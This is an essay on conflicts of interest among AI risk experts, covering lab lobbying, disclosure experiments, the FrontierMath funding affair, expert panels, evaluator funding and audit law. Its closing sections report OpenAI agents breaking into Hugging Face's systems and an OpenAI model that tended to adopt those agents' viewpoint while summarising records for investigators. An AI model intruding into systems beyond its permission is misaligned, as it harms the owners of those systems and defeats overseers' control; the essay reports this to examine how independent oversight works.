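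A company's support for a rule that costs it little is weak evidence of sincerity, and also weak evidence of capture, since the rule exempts its smallest competitors. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's defence of the company in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He noted that many of the rules it favoured exempt companies below some level of revenue or training cost.

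An exemption for startups does not protect all of Anthropic's rivals. Suppose that obeying a rule costs any company $20 million a year. The exemption would save a startup with $40 million in annual revenue from losing half of it. Anthropic would lose 0.03% of its revenue, while a competitor earning $600 million would lose 3.3%. Amodei's reply therefore answers Andreessen's complaint about startups better than it would answer a similar complaint from a mid-sized lab.

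Two other policies fit the capture charge better than state safety laws do. Anthropic lobbies on export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and has long wanted tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, where some of its competitors are. It also did not sign a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others defended open-weight models. The letter also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output (Willison, 2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gives security reasons for both positions, and they may be good reasons, but both positions also serve its commercial interests, so nobody can tell from the policies alone which motive was decisive.

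The timing of a warning is a better test of its motive. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was the lead author of a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Neither man was promoting a chatbot at the time. But Altman was about to recruit researchers and donors for OpenAI, whose purpose was to make AI safe, so the warning may have been useful to him even in 2015.

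### What the prospectus adds

The State of AI, an online publication, argues that the warning of catastrophic or existential risks in Anthropic's prospectus counts for more than years of public statements. It says those statements were easy to make and good for the brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors.

Legal liability mostly pushes a company to disclose more risks in its prospectus. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, but hardly ever over one it disclosed that never came about. Anthropic's leaders had also talked about extinction for years, so shareholders could have used those statements as evidence if the prospectus had omitted it. Cautious lawyers would have included the warning whether or not management believed it, so its inclusion is very weak evidence that management does.

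The wording also flatters the company. In the sentence NPR quotes, Anthropic says advanced AI could pose these risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", and responsible development is what it says it sells. Anthropic also tells investors that its own safeguards may prove inadequate, which is more awkward for the company but resembles the warnings that companies of every kind give about their products. Still, the prospectus does rule out the possibility that Anthropic was frightening the public while telling investors there was nothing to fear.

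The mildness of Amodei's proposals is better evidence for critics who think the warnings are hype. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* asks why he wants so little done if he believes extreme danger is close. This mismatch supports the argument that the warnings are advertising. It undermines the argument that they are an attempt at regulatory capture, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would ask for more of it.

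### The argument that companies gain from reassurance

The opposite argument is that companies have an incentive to play down the danger of their products, because fear reduces sales and makes voters want regulation, and because lawyers can quote a company's warnings against it in court. Employees and grantees would be expected to learn to play down the danger too.

Most of the evidence from lobbying and elections fits this argument. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have let the state sue the developers of the most expensive models for catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill's enforcement, then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Nvidia, which opposes limits on selling chips to China, spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before.

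The rules that companies resist also tend to be the expensive ones. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". By then the government was less likely to impose licences and OpenAI had far more products to release. Altman may have honestly changed his mind. The capture theory predicts that he would have come to favour licensing more, since OpenAI could more easily afford a licence and had more rivals to keep out.

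Like warnings, reassuring opinions can predate commercial interests. In 2016, when Facebook had no chatbot to sell, Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. But his company used AI throughout its products and would have disliked attention from regulators.

Meta's filings for investors are as uninformative here as Anthropic's. Its annual reports warn shareholders that its AI may produce biased, inaccurate or harmful output. This doesn't show that Meta was secretly worried while it reassured the public, because the law gives Meta the same motive for caution that it gives Anthropic.

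On regulation and present harms, then, the reassurance argument fits most large companies better, but it poorly explains what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say about extinction. Both arguments also describe only what would suit a company. A safety researcher's opinion may follow the company's interest, go against it or have nothing to do with it.

### Believing in the danger and building anyway

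Lab staff may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and that their own lab should still build it. In a September 2026 essay that NPR quotes, Amodei argued that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to "authoritarian powers", while building too fast would be reckless. He called Anthropic's course "a middle way".

A hypothetical example shows how little self-deception this view would need. Suppose an employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if their careful lab drops out of the race and 18% if it carries on. On those estimates, the lab should carry on despite the risk. But suppose the lab's presence speeds up its competitors, so the true chance if it carries on is 22%. Then the lab should stop, and the employee has reached the wrong decision by overestimating its good influence by four percentage points.

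Nobody can measure that difference of a few points, yet whether the employee has to give up a salary and shares depends on it. Motivated reasoning could easily bias the employee's judgement of the difference without changing the overall estimate.

A high estimate of the risk may even make a job at a lab easier to justify, because the more dangerous AI looks, the more it seems to matter that careful people build it first. In that case, an employee who puts the risk at 18% is not speaking against the employer's interest, as they would be if they said that the lab's presence makes things worse.

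The rival explanation, which does not involve bias, is that if each lab expects the others to carry on, all of them could want a slowdown and none of them start one. Altman has called the competition between developers "a bad thing", and Amodei signed the July letter in which lab employees asked the US government to help slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says there is merit in the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, but expecting the others to carry on could keep any one lab from stopping first.

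### Grantees, critics of present harms, and investors

Grants from donors who fear catastrophe push experts towards higher estimates of the risk, because a grantee who decided the danger was small would be arguing against funding their own job. The timing suggests that this doesn't explain the views of the field's founders. Eliezer Yudkowsky started what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligent AI. Within a few years he had decided that it would be lethal by default, long before anyone offered large grants for work on that danger. People entering the field now are in a different position, because well-paid jobs are available to those who are worried.

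Some donors who fear an AI catastrophe own Anthropic shares or have friends at the company, and Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Dependence on these donors would push grantees to rate the danger from AI as high but judge Anthropic's safety conduct favourably.

Academics who study AI's present harms have the opposite incentive. Foundations pay for work on surveillance and biased hiring software, journalists quote those who do it, and a scholar who found that hiring software had become fair would have less to write about. If money and attention are limited, these academics also gain when people see talk of extinction as a distraction or think AI is less capable than its makers say.

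The incentive is real, but outsiders can check this research more easily than most. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Anybody with the photographs could repeat the test, and a follow-up audit found that the companies had since cut their errors. A biased researcher can still choose to study only the systems that fail. This research also did not always help the researcher's career, since Gebru lost a job at Google over a paper on the harms of language models.

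The expected direction on regulation is clear for investors and for companies that profit from open models, and so is their conduct. Nvidia gains from free models that anyone can run because it sells the chips to run them. Andreessen's firm helped pay for Leading the Future. The election results suggest that the money bought little. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed in November lost. None of this shows that investors' doubts about catastrophe are insincere, since people who think a technology is harmless are more likely to invest in it.

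OpenAI's signature on the open-weights letter is harder to explain by profit, because the company earns most of its money from closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asks whether the companies meant it. Signing a letter requires little of a company, and OpenAI, which has a few open models of its own, may have valued the goodwill.

### People whose incentives changed

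If a tie distorts judgement, the judgement might shift when the tie ends. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, joined Google in 2013 when it bought his company. He left in May 2023, aged 75, and became one of the most prominent people warning that AI might escape human control. He said on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google".

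Hinton changed his mind about the danger of AI before he left Google, so the dates don't support the idea that Google's money had kept him from seeing it. In March, while Google still employed him, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. By his own account, the abilities of the newest language models had convinced him that machines might overtake people far sooner than the 30 to 50 years he used to expect.

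Hinton's case is, however, good evidence about how dependence affects what experts say. He didn't report that Google had told him to keep quiet, but he had been considering how his words would affect the company anyway, even though he was old and wealthy enough to have little to fear from it. A 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage and unsold shares would probably give that effect more weight.

He also said on leaving that Google had acted very responsibly. His praise was more credible than a current employee's, which would have had little credibility, though he may still have had friends at the company or owned shares in it.

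Leaving also gave Hinton new incentives. Andreessen, who linked to a report of the resignation, suggests that inventors who confess to a terrible invention are claiming credit for its importance. Hinton had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so he needed the credit less than most. But someone who has become famous for a warning has a reason to keep giving it, and his later statements need more discounting for that reason than the one he made to CBS.

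Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has for years ridiculed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, critics could attribute this opinion to his employer. He left in late 2025 to start his own company, and his opinion didn't change. This is some evidence that it didn't depend on his Meta salary, but the evidence is weak because his new company is a bet that today's language models are a dead end, which gives him a commercial reason to think they pose no great threat.

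Holden Karnofsky moved the other way, from giving grants to working at a lab. In October 2023 he wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him alone, though he was unsure about partial pauses. Now at Anthropic, he argues for risk reduction that doesn't slow companies down. A person can consistently want a global pause and, without one, look for other ways to reduce risk. His job also can't fully explain the difference, because he was already married to one of Anthropic's founders when he wrote in favor of a pause.

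### Why opposite biases need not cancel

On a panel with a lab employee, someone from a safety nonprofit, an academic critic and an investor, conflicting interests give each member a reason to look for flaws in what the others say. But their errors cancel out only under conditions that rarely hold, so the panel's overall judgement can still be wrong.

Opposing biases can offset each other only if they concern the same judgement. If investors underestimate fraud and grantees overestimate the chance of extinction, a government that listens to both will do too little about fraud and too much about extinction.

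Opposing biases cancel out in an average only if they add up to the same amount on each side. If 80 experts put a risk ten percentage points too high and 20 put it ten points too low, the average is six points too high. Nobody knows how large the biases are for AI risk, or how many experts lean each way, so a listener can't tell whether the average is too high or too low.

Averaging two experts' estimates can give a badly wrong answer even when their errors are equal and opposite. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%, and one expert overstates it tenfold while another understates it tenfold. Their estimates of 10% and 0.1% average about 5%, five times the truth. Multiplying the two estimates and taking the square root would give exactly 1%, but to choose that method, a listener would have to know that the experts were wrong by equal factors rather than equal amounts.

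Opponents can also share an error. Lab employees, donors worried about AI risk and investors in AI startups disagree about catastrophe and regulation, but they all have an incentive to believe that AI will soon be extremely capable, because the lab's share price, the donor's cause and the investor's returns depend on it. In the table, only the academic critic of present harms has an incentive to doubt it. If the others are wrong about how fast AI will improve, their disagreements on other questions won't expose the mistake. But they may be right, and a listener who discounts them all for self-interest would then be unprepared.

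## What disclosing interests does and does not achieve

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is for the expert to disclose the tie, so that readers can discount the expert's conclusions accordingly. To do that, readers need to know how large the tie is, which way it pushes the expert, and how much it is likely to have changed their judgement. "The author has received funding from OpenAI" provides none of this information. The funding could be $500 for a train ticket and a hotel, or a $2 million grant. Readers who know only that a tie exists can trust the author's conclusions less, but they can't correct for its effect.

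Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, adds the further condition that the disclosure must not itself do harm that the reader fails to correct.

Disclosure could also work even if readers don't discount what experts say, if experts turn down money they would be embarrassed to declare. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that when public warnings about health and safety help, they more often do so by changing how companies behave than by changing what readers do.

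### What authors have to declare

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose disclosure rules differ widely. NeurIPS (2026) asks for the most detail, and the conference already had a similar rule in 2020. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* asks for less. The ACM FAccT (2026) guide, for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, leaves disclosure to authors.

| Venue | What authors declare | Years covered | Who sees it |
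|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Money, computing and other support for the paper, plus other relevant financial ties of any size | 3 | Readers of the final version |
| ICML | Financial or other substantive conflicts | Not stated | Senior organisers at submission; readers get a brief summary |
| FAccT | Funding, dual posts and outside interests, if the authors choose | Not stated | Readers of the final version |
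| *Nature*, *PNAS*, *Science* | Competing interests | 3, 4 and 5 | Readers of the article |

Authors who submit to FAccT must disclose whether they used a chatbot to help with grammar, or risk rejection, but they don't have to disclose a grant from the company that makes the chatbot. ICML reviewers may judge a paper about a company's product without knowing that the company funded the paper, because the organisers usually withhold this information to keep authors anonymous.

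NeurIPS gives honoraria, sabbaticals and donated hardware as examples of financial ties, but not shares or options. Authors also don't have to declare an organisation they have listed as their main employer. Readers can therefore see that an author works at Anthropic, but may not learn whether they own $50,000 or $50 million of its shares.

These rules do not always apply to preprints. Researchers often post a paper on the server arXiv long before a conference accepts it. NeurIPS allows this and requires the funding statement only in the final version, so people who read the paper on arXiv may see the statement late or never.

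Hardly anyone checks declarations. NeurIPS and ICML can punish misconduct, but only if someone notices it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found few formal mechanisms for checking declarations at journals either. Meta's research blog listed more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. Some recipients may have published nothing related to their award. In several other papers, authors thanked a company for funding but declared no competing interests, which looks more like confusion about the rules than concealment. In a later study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that most of the papers with company ties didn't disclose them.

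### Experiments in which disclosure backfired

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in an experiment where estimators guessed the value of coins in jars with help from advisers. Each of the 147 students who took part played one of these roles. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for closer guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. In one version, a note in large type told estimators about the adviser's conflict of interest.

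| What advisers gained from | Average advice | Difference from the true average, $18.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $1.68 too low |
| High guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $2.00 too high |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $6.00 too high |

Estimators didn't discount enough to make up for the advisers' extra exaggeration. They earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't, and their advisers earned more. For example, an estimator who knew about the conflict and took $3 off the average advice would still guess $3 too high, whereas one who accepted the average advice when the conflict was undisclosed would guess only $2 too high.

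Advisers who disclose an interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they think it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations. People judged misleading advice less unethical if it followed a disclosure. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected listeners to dismiss anything too extreme.

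Listeners also struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Warning them that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low made no significant difference.

Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, found that disclosure can make people more likely to follow advice even though they trust it less. In their experiment, an adviser recommended one of two prize draws. One was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers could win something only if the chooser took the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of choosers followed the advice if the adviser hadn't disclosed the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the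 advice less, but felt awkward about refusing it because that might look like an accusation of corruption or an unwillingness to help the adviser.

### When disclosure helps

In follow-up experiments, people were better at resisting bad advice when they had time to think, when they decided in private, or when an outside source secretly told them about the adviser's conflict of interest. Someone reading an AI expert's report alone therefore faces less pressure than a senator questioning the expert in person.

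A second adviser without a conflict can help too, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that this worked only when people knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. Advice on AI risk seldom meets these conditions. Few experts have no relevant ties, and nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe, so an estimate that is far too high or too low may not look biased.

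Other researchers have had some success letting listeners punish biased advisers or giving listeners many rounds of feedback. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect, and they suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. These remedies depend on people being able to check the advice soon, so they could work for forecasts of next year's AI abilities but would do little for forecasts of human extinction.

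Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the encouraging experiments because many make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The discouraging experiments are artificial too. A student playing for a few dollars has no professional standing to lose, and an AI researcher is unlikely to exaggerate three times as much because they disclosed a funder. The failure to discount biased advice enough is more likely to carry over to AI research. The coin-jar estimators knew exactly which way their advisers wanted to push them and still discounted too little, and readers of AI research usually know less about an author's incentives.

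### FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to measure AI's abilities, which are important to forecasts of catastrophic risk. It paid more than 60 mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 for each problem they contributed. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* says Epoch AI didn't tell them clearly who was funding the work or who would have access to it.

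OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark, and owned them. Epoch AI described the benchmark in a paper in November 2024, but needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. The first four versions of the paper on arXiv did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A fifth version of the paper, posted the same day as the announcement, thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

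The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The business press was covering it by 21 January, as in Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that keeping contributors uninformed had been a mistake. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later said that its contract had allowed it to tell all of them that a lab was paying. So the contract explains why Epoch AI didn't name OpenAI, but not why many contributors didn't know that any AI company was involved.

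The December acknowledgement left out that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions, which was the fact readers most needed. Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on them. Even if OpenAI kept its word, it could test experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score, an advantage its rivals didn't have.

Besiroglu said Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician said the team was still developing this set and couldn't vouch for the 25% score until it had used the set, though he personally believed the score was genuine. Epoch AI then said it was finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

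None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but contributors lost the chance to refuse. Some people on the forum thought mathematicians had joined to help warn the world about dangerous AI, not to give a developer a target.

Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness. A strict disclosure rule would have helped, because Epoch AI could have told OpenAI that a secrecy clause would prevent it from publishing the paper.

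Epoch AI promised to publish its industry funding and data access agreements, and to tell future contributors about them before they took part. Its *Funders* page now lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that Epoch AI invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares. The grants listed from Coefficient Giving since 2022 total about $48 million, but the page gives no amounts for company contracts, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI has paid.

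### What a useful declaration would contain

An AI risk expert's declaration of interests should give readers enough detail to judge what the expert could lose and who could take it away.

| Tie | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Shares and options | The company, a rough value, and when the expert can sell |
| Computing credits | The donor, a rough value, and whether the expert can spend them elsewhere |
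| Model access | Whether the company can withdraw it, choose the tests or cut the report |
| Philanthropic grants | The grantmaker, the main donor behind it, the share of the expert's budget, and the renewal date |
| Confidentiality terms | Whether any agreement limits what the expert can reveal or criticise |
| Close personal ties | Whether a partner, relative or close friend works for a lab or funder with a stake in the subject |

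Company salaries, grants and consulting fees belong in the declaration too. An invented example might read:

> I own between $100,000 and $1 million of shares in Company A, where I worked until 2024, and I can't sell them before next spring. I have agreed not to criticise Company A. A third of my laboratory's budget comes from Foundation B, which will decide in June whether to renew it. Company C, where my partner works, lets me use an unreleased model and can withdraw access at any time. It read this report before publication and asked for no changes.

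The declaration would show a reader that the expert's silence about Company A's faults is not evidence that it has none, and that criticism of Company C would carry more weight because it goes against the expert's interests. It doesn't show how far these ties have changed the expert's opinion, because the expert probably doesn't know. Cain points out that people tend to imagine conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, when the bias is more often unconscious. So even a sincere assurance that "funding did not influence this work" is weak evidence that it didn't.

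Some agreements forbid signatories from revealing that the agreement exists. A commenter on the FrontierMath post suggested asking organisations whether they have hidden funders and letting them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". Experts could answer questions about their contracts in the same way, and "can't reply" would itself be informative.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that experts with no ties say exactly which ties they don't have. Their own declaration even includes conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

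Cain warns that people may rearrange their affairs to avoid disclosure. If the threshold were $10,000, for example, a company could pay $9,000. The NeurIPS disclosure rule avoids this problem because it covers payments of any size.

### Privacy and guilt by association

Such a declaration reveals a lot about an expert's wealth and relationships, and the expert's partner may not have agreed to that. Other fields already ask for some of this information. The Scientist's *Med journals adopt disclosure rules* describes a form that covers the finances of spouses and children under 18, as well as relevant political, personal and religious associations. The Publication Plan's *Nature journals ask for disclosure of non-financial conflicts of interest* (2018) reports that those journals began asking about unpaid roles in advocacy groups and companies.

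Experts can protect some of their privacy by giving amounts in broad bands and leaving relatives unnamed. They could also give the details in confidence to a journal or a legislature's staff, much as ICML's authors do, though readers would then have to trust whoever saw them. How much detail experts give should depend on their influence. It is reasonable to ask more of someone advising a government on whether to restrict frontier models than of a student who ran one experiment for a paper.

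The other objection is that people will use declarations to dismiss good work. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which participants playing patients heard a recorded doctor recommend a treatment. The advice was the same for everyone, but those who also heard the doctor declare a financial interest trusted the doctor less, even though they couldn't tell whether the advice was bad. In a survey of real patients, by contrast, more than 90% had little or no worry about researchers' ties to drug companies. A declaration can therefore reduce trust in an honest expert without helping readers judge the advice.

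Judging experts by the ties they disclose is especially unfair when disclosure is voluntary, because an expert who lists every tie looks worse than one who lists none. Asking every expert the same questions would reduce the unfairness, since one with something to hide would have to refuse to answer or lie.

Detailed declarations can also protect experts from false accusations. When Bass said METR was on Anthropic's payroll, readers could check the claim against METR's published account of who funds it and whose money it refuses.

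## Panels, audits and funding rules meant to protect independence

Disclosing a tie does not remove it. Other safeguards keep people with ties out of decisions, or change who pays experts and who can shut them out. Each reduces some kinds of dependence but not others, and most sacrifice expertise, speed or both.

### Three AI panels and a cancer agency

Governments can now consult at least three expert panels on AI risks ranging from present harms to catastrophe. The oldest writes the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. Staff at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final content.

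The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three of its bodies, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. This stops one employer from dominating the panel, but any number of members could share a funder. The post is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members need income from elsewhere.

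Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says they adopted a vague resolution that didn't specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest. Members disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures.

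In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the UN panel for naming its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without disclosing amounts, conditions or members' interests. They say this isn't evidence of capture, but readers have to piece together even innocent ties from separate documents. For example, Bengio co-chairs the panel, and his nonprofit LawZero expects money from the German government, which also helps fund the panel.

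Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Stricter membership rules wouldn't solve this, because members with no ties to developers can still trust a misleading company report.

The EU has the strictest entry rule of the three. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 members that can alert the European AI Office to dangerous general-purpose models. Members must be independent of any AI provider, and their declarations of interests are public. The drawback is that frontier lab staff cannot join, however much they know about their lab's models.

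At the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, scientists without conflicts of interest decide how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. Scientists who have a conflict but also essential knowledge can join the discussion as "invited specialists", but they can't chair the meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the verdict. The rule also covers conflicts outside industry. When IARC assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its invited specialist was Christopher Portier, who had a part-time salary from an environmental group.

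The three panels provide less independence than three separately led panels would, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs another. A minister who finds that those two agree shouldn't count this as two separate opinions.

### How evaluators pay their way

Nonprofits that test AI models have chosen opposite ways of protecting their independence from AI companies. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and frontier lab staff. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was previously open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. One drawback of refusing this money is that it makes hiring experts harder. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited whom METR could hire while AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing".

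Apollo Research charges companies a market rate for evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. It also refuses grants from companies it evaluates. This rule apparently doesn't cover pooled money, because a month after publishing the norms, Apollo received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which companies partly fund.

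An evaluator that charges fees doesn't have to depend on philanthropists, but a client can hire someone else after a harsh report. Relying on donations instead avoids that risk but makes the evaluator dependent on donors. Epoch AI takes both company contracts and large grants. None of these policies prevents a company from withdrawing access to its models.

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer could meet that condition while relying on Anthropic for models to study.

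The most detailed proposals come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that:

- lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs
- people wait for a set period before moving between a lab and its auditor, in either direction
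- audit firms avoid depending on any one client for much of their income
- standard contracts replace the private deals that let companies shop around for a lenient auditor

The limit on income from one client would be hard to meet with so few frontier labs. Other industries often set it at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. Suppose a firm audits five labs for $2 million each. It would need more than $3.3 million of other income to get each lab below 15%, and more than $10 million to get each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

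Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that could gain from a rule requiring audits. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees, The Decoder reports. METR would have refused these employees' money. Brundage defends accepting it by saying that the donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, which may be true.

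### The OpenAI investigation as a test

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how independent an evaluator can be under a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Redwood is due a large grant from Coefficient Giving, where Cotra used to work, so METR and Redwood were not entirely independent checks on each other.

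METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI paid no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of its models for free. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training, which are among the questions a regulator would most want answered.

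Access improved during the investigation. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI twice invited them back. By the end they had about 1,300 records and had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They say the extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the report would have been based on less than a quarter of those records, and the public would have had no easy way of knowing what was missing.

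The team couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. The team also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. The records were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR says the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the team without the team noticing. If OpenAI had allowed another developer's model to process the records as well, the two models would have been less likely to make the same errors.

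OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had over 100. The investigators could say where a cut mattered, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. In an earlier pilot, by contrast, METR gave the four participating companies no editorial control, though each decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

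In a footnote, the investigators write that they were "consciously aware" that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on cuts. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is direct evidence that dependence on access influenced how independent experts wrote, but not that it changed what they concluded. The report's facts are therefore more reliable than its tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

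### What the law requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the results. The table compares the audit with the OpenAI investigation. Some details of the audit come from the version of the bill that passed the state Senate, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

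| | OpenAI investigation, 2026 | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the investigators | OpenAI | The developer |
| Who sets the questions | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The law |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | A fee that can't depend on the findings |
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, some on request | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
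| What the company can cut | Any non-public information | Trade secrets, and material that security, public safety or other laws protect |
| Can the company refuse next time? | Yes | No, but it can hire a different auditor |

The last row shows the biggest improvement. An Illinois auditor need not worry, as METR's investigators did, that a harsh report will end the audits. But the auditor can still lose the client, and the law appears to lack both the limit on income from one client and the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose. The Senate's version requires auditors to list any conflicts of interest among their staff, but doesn't require an auditor who owns shares in the developer to step aside.

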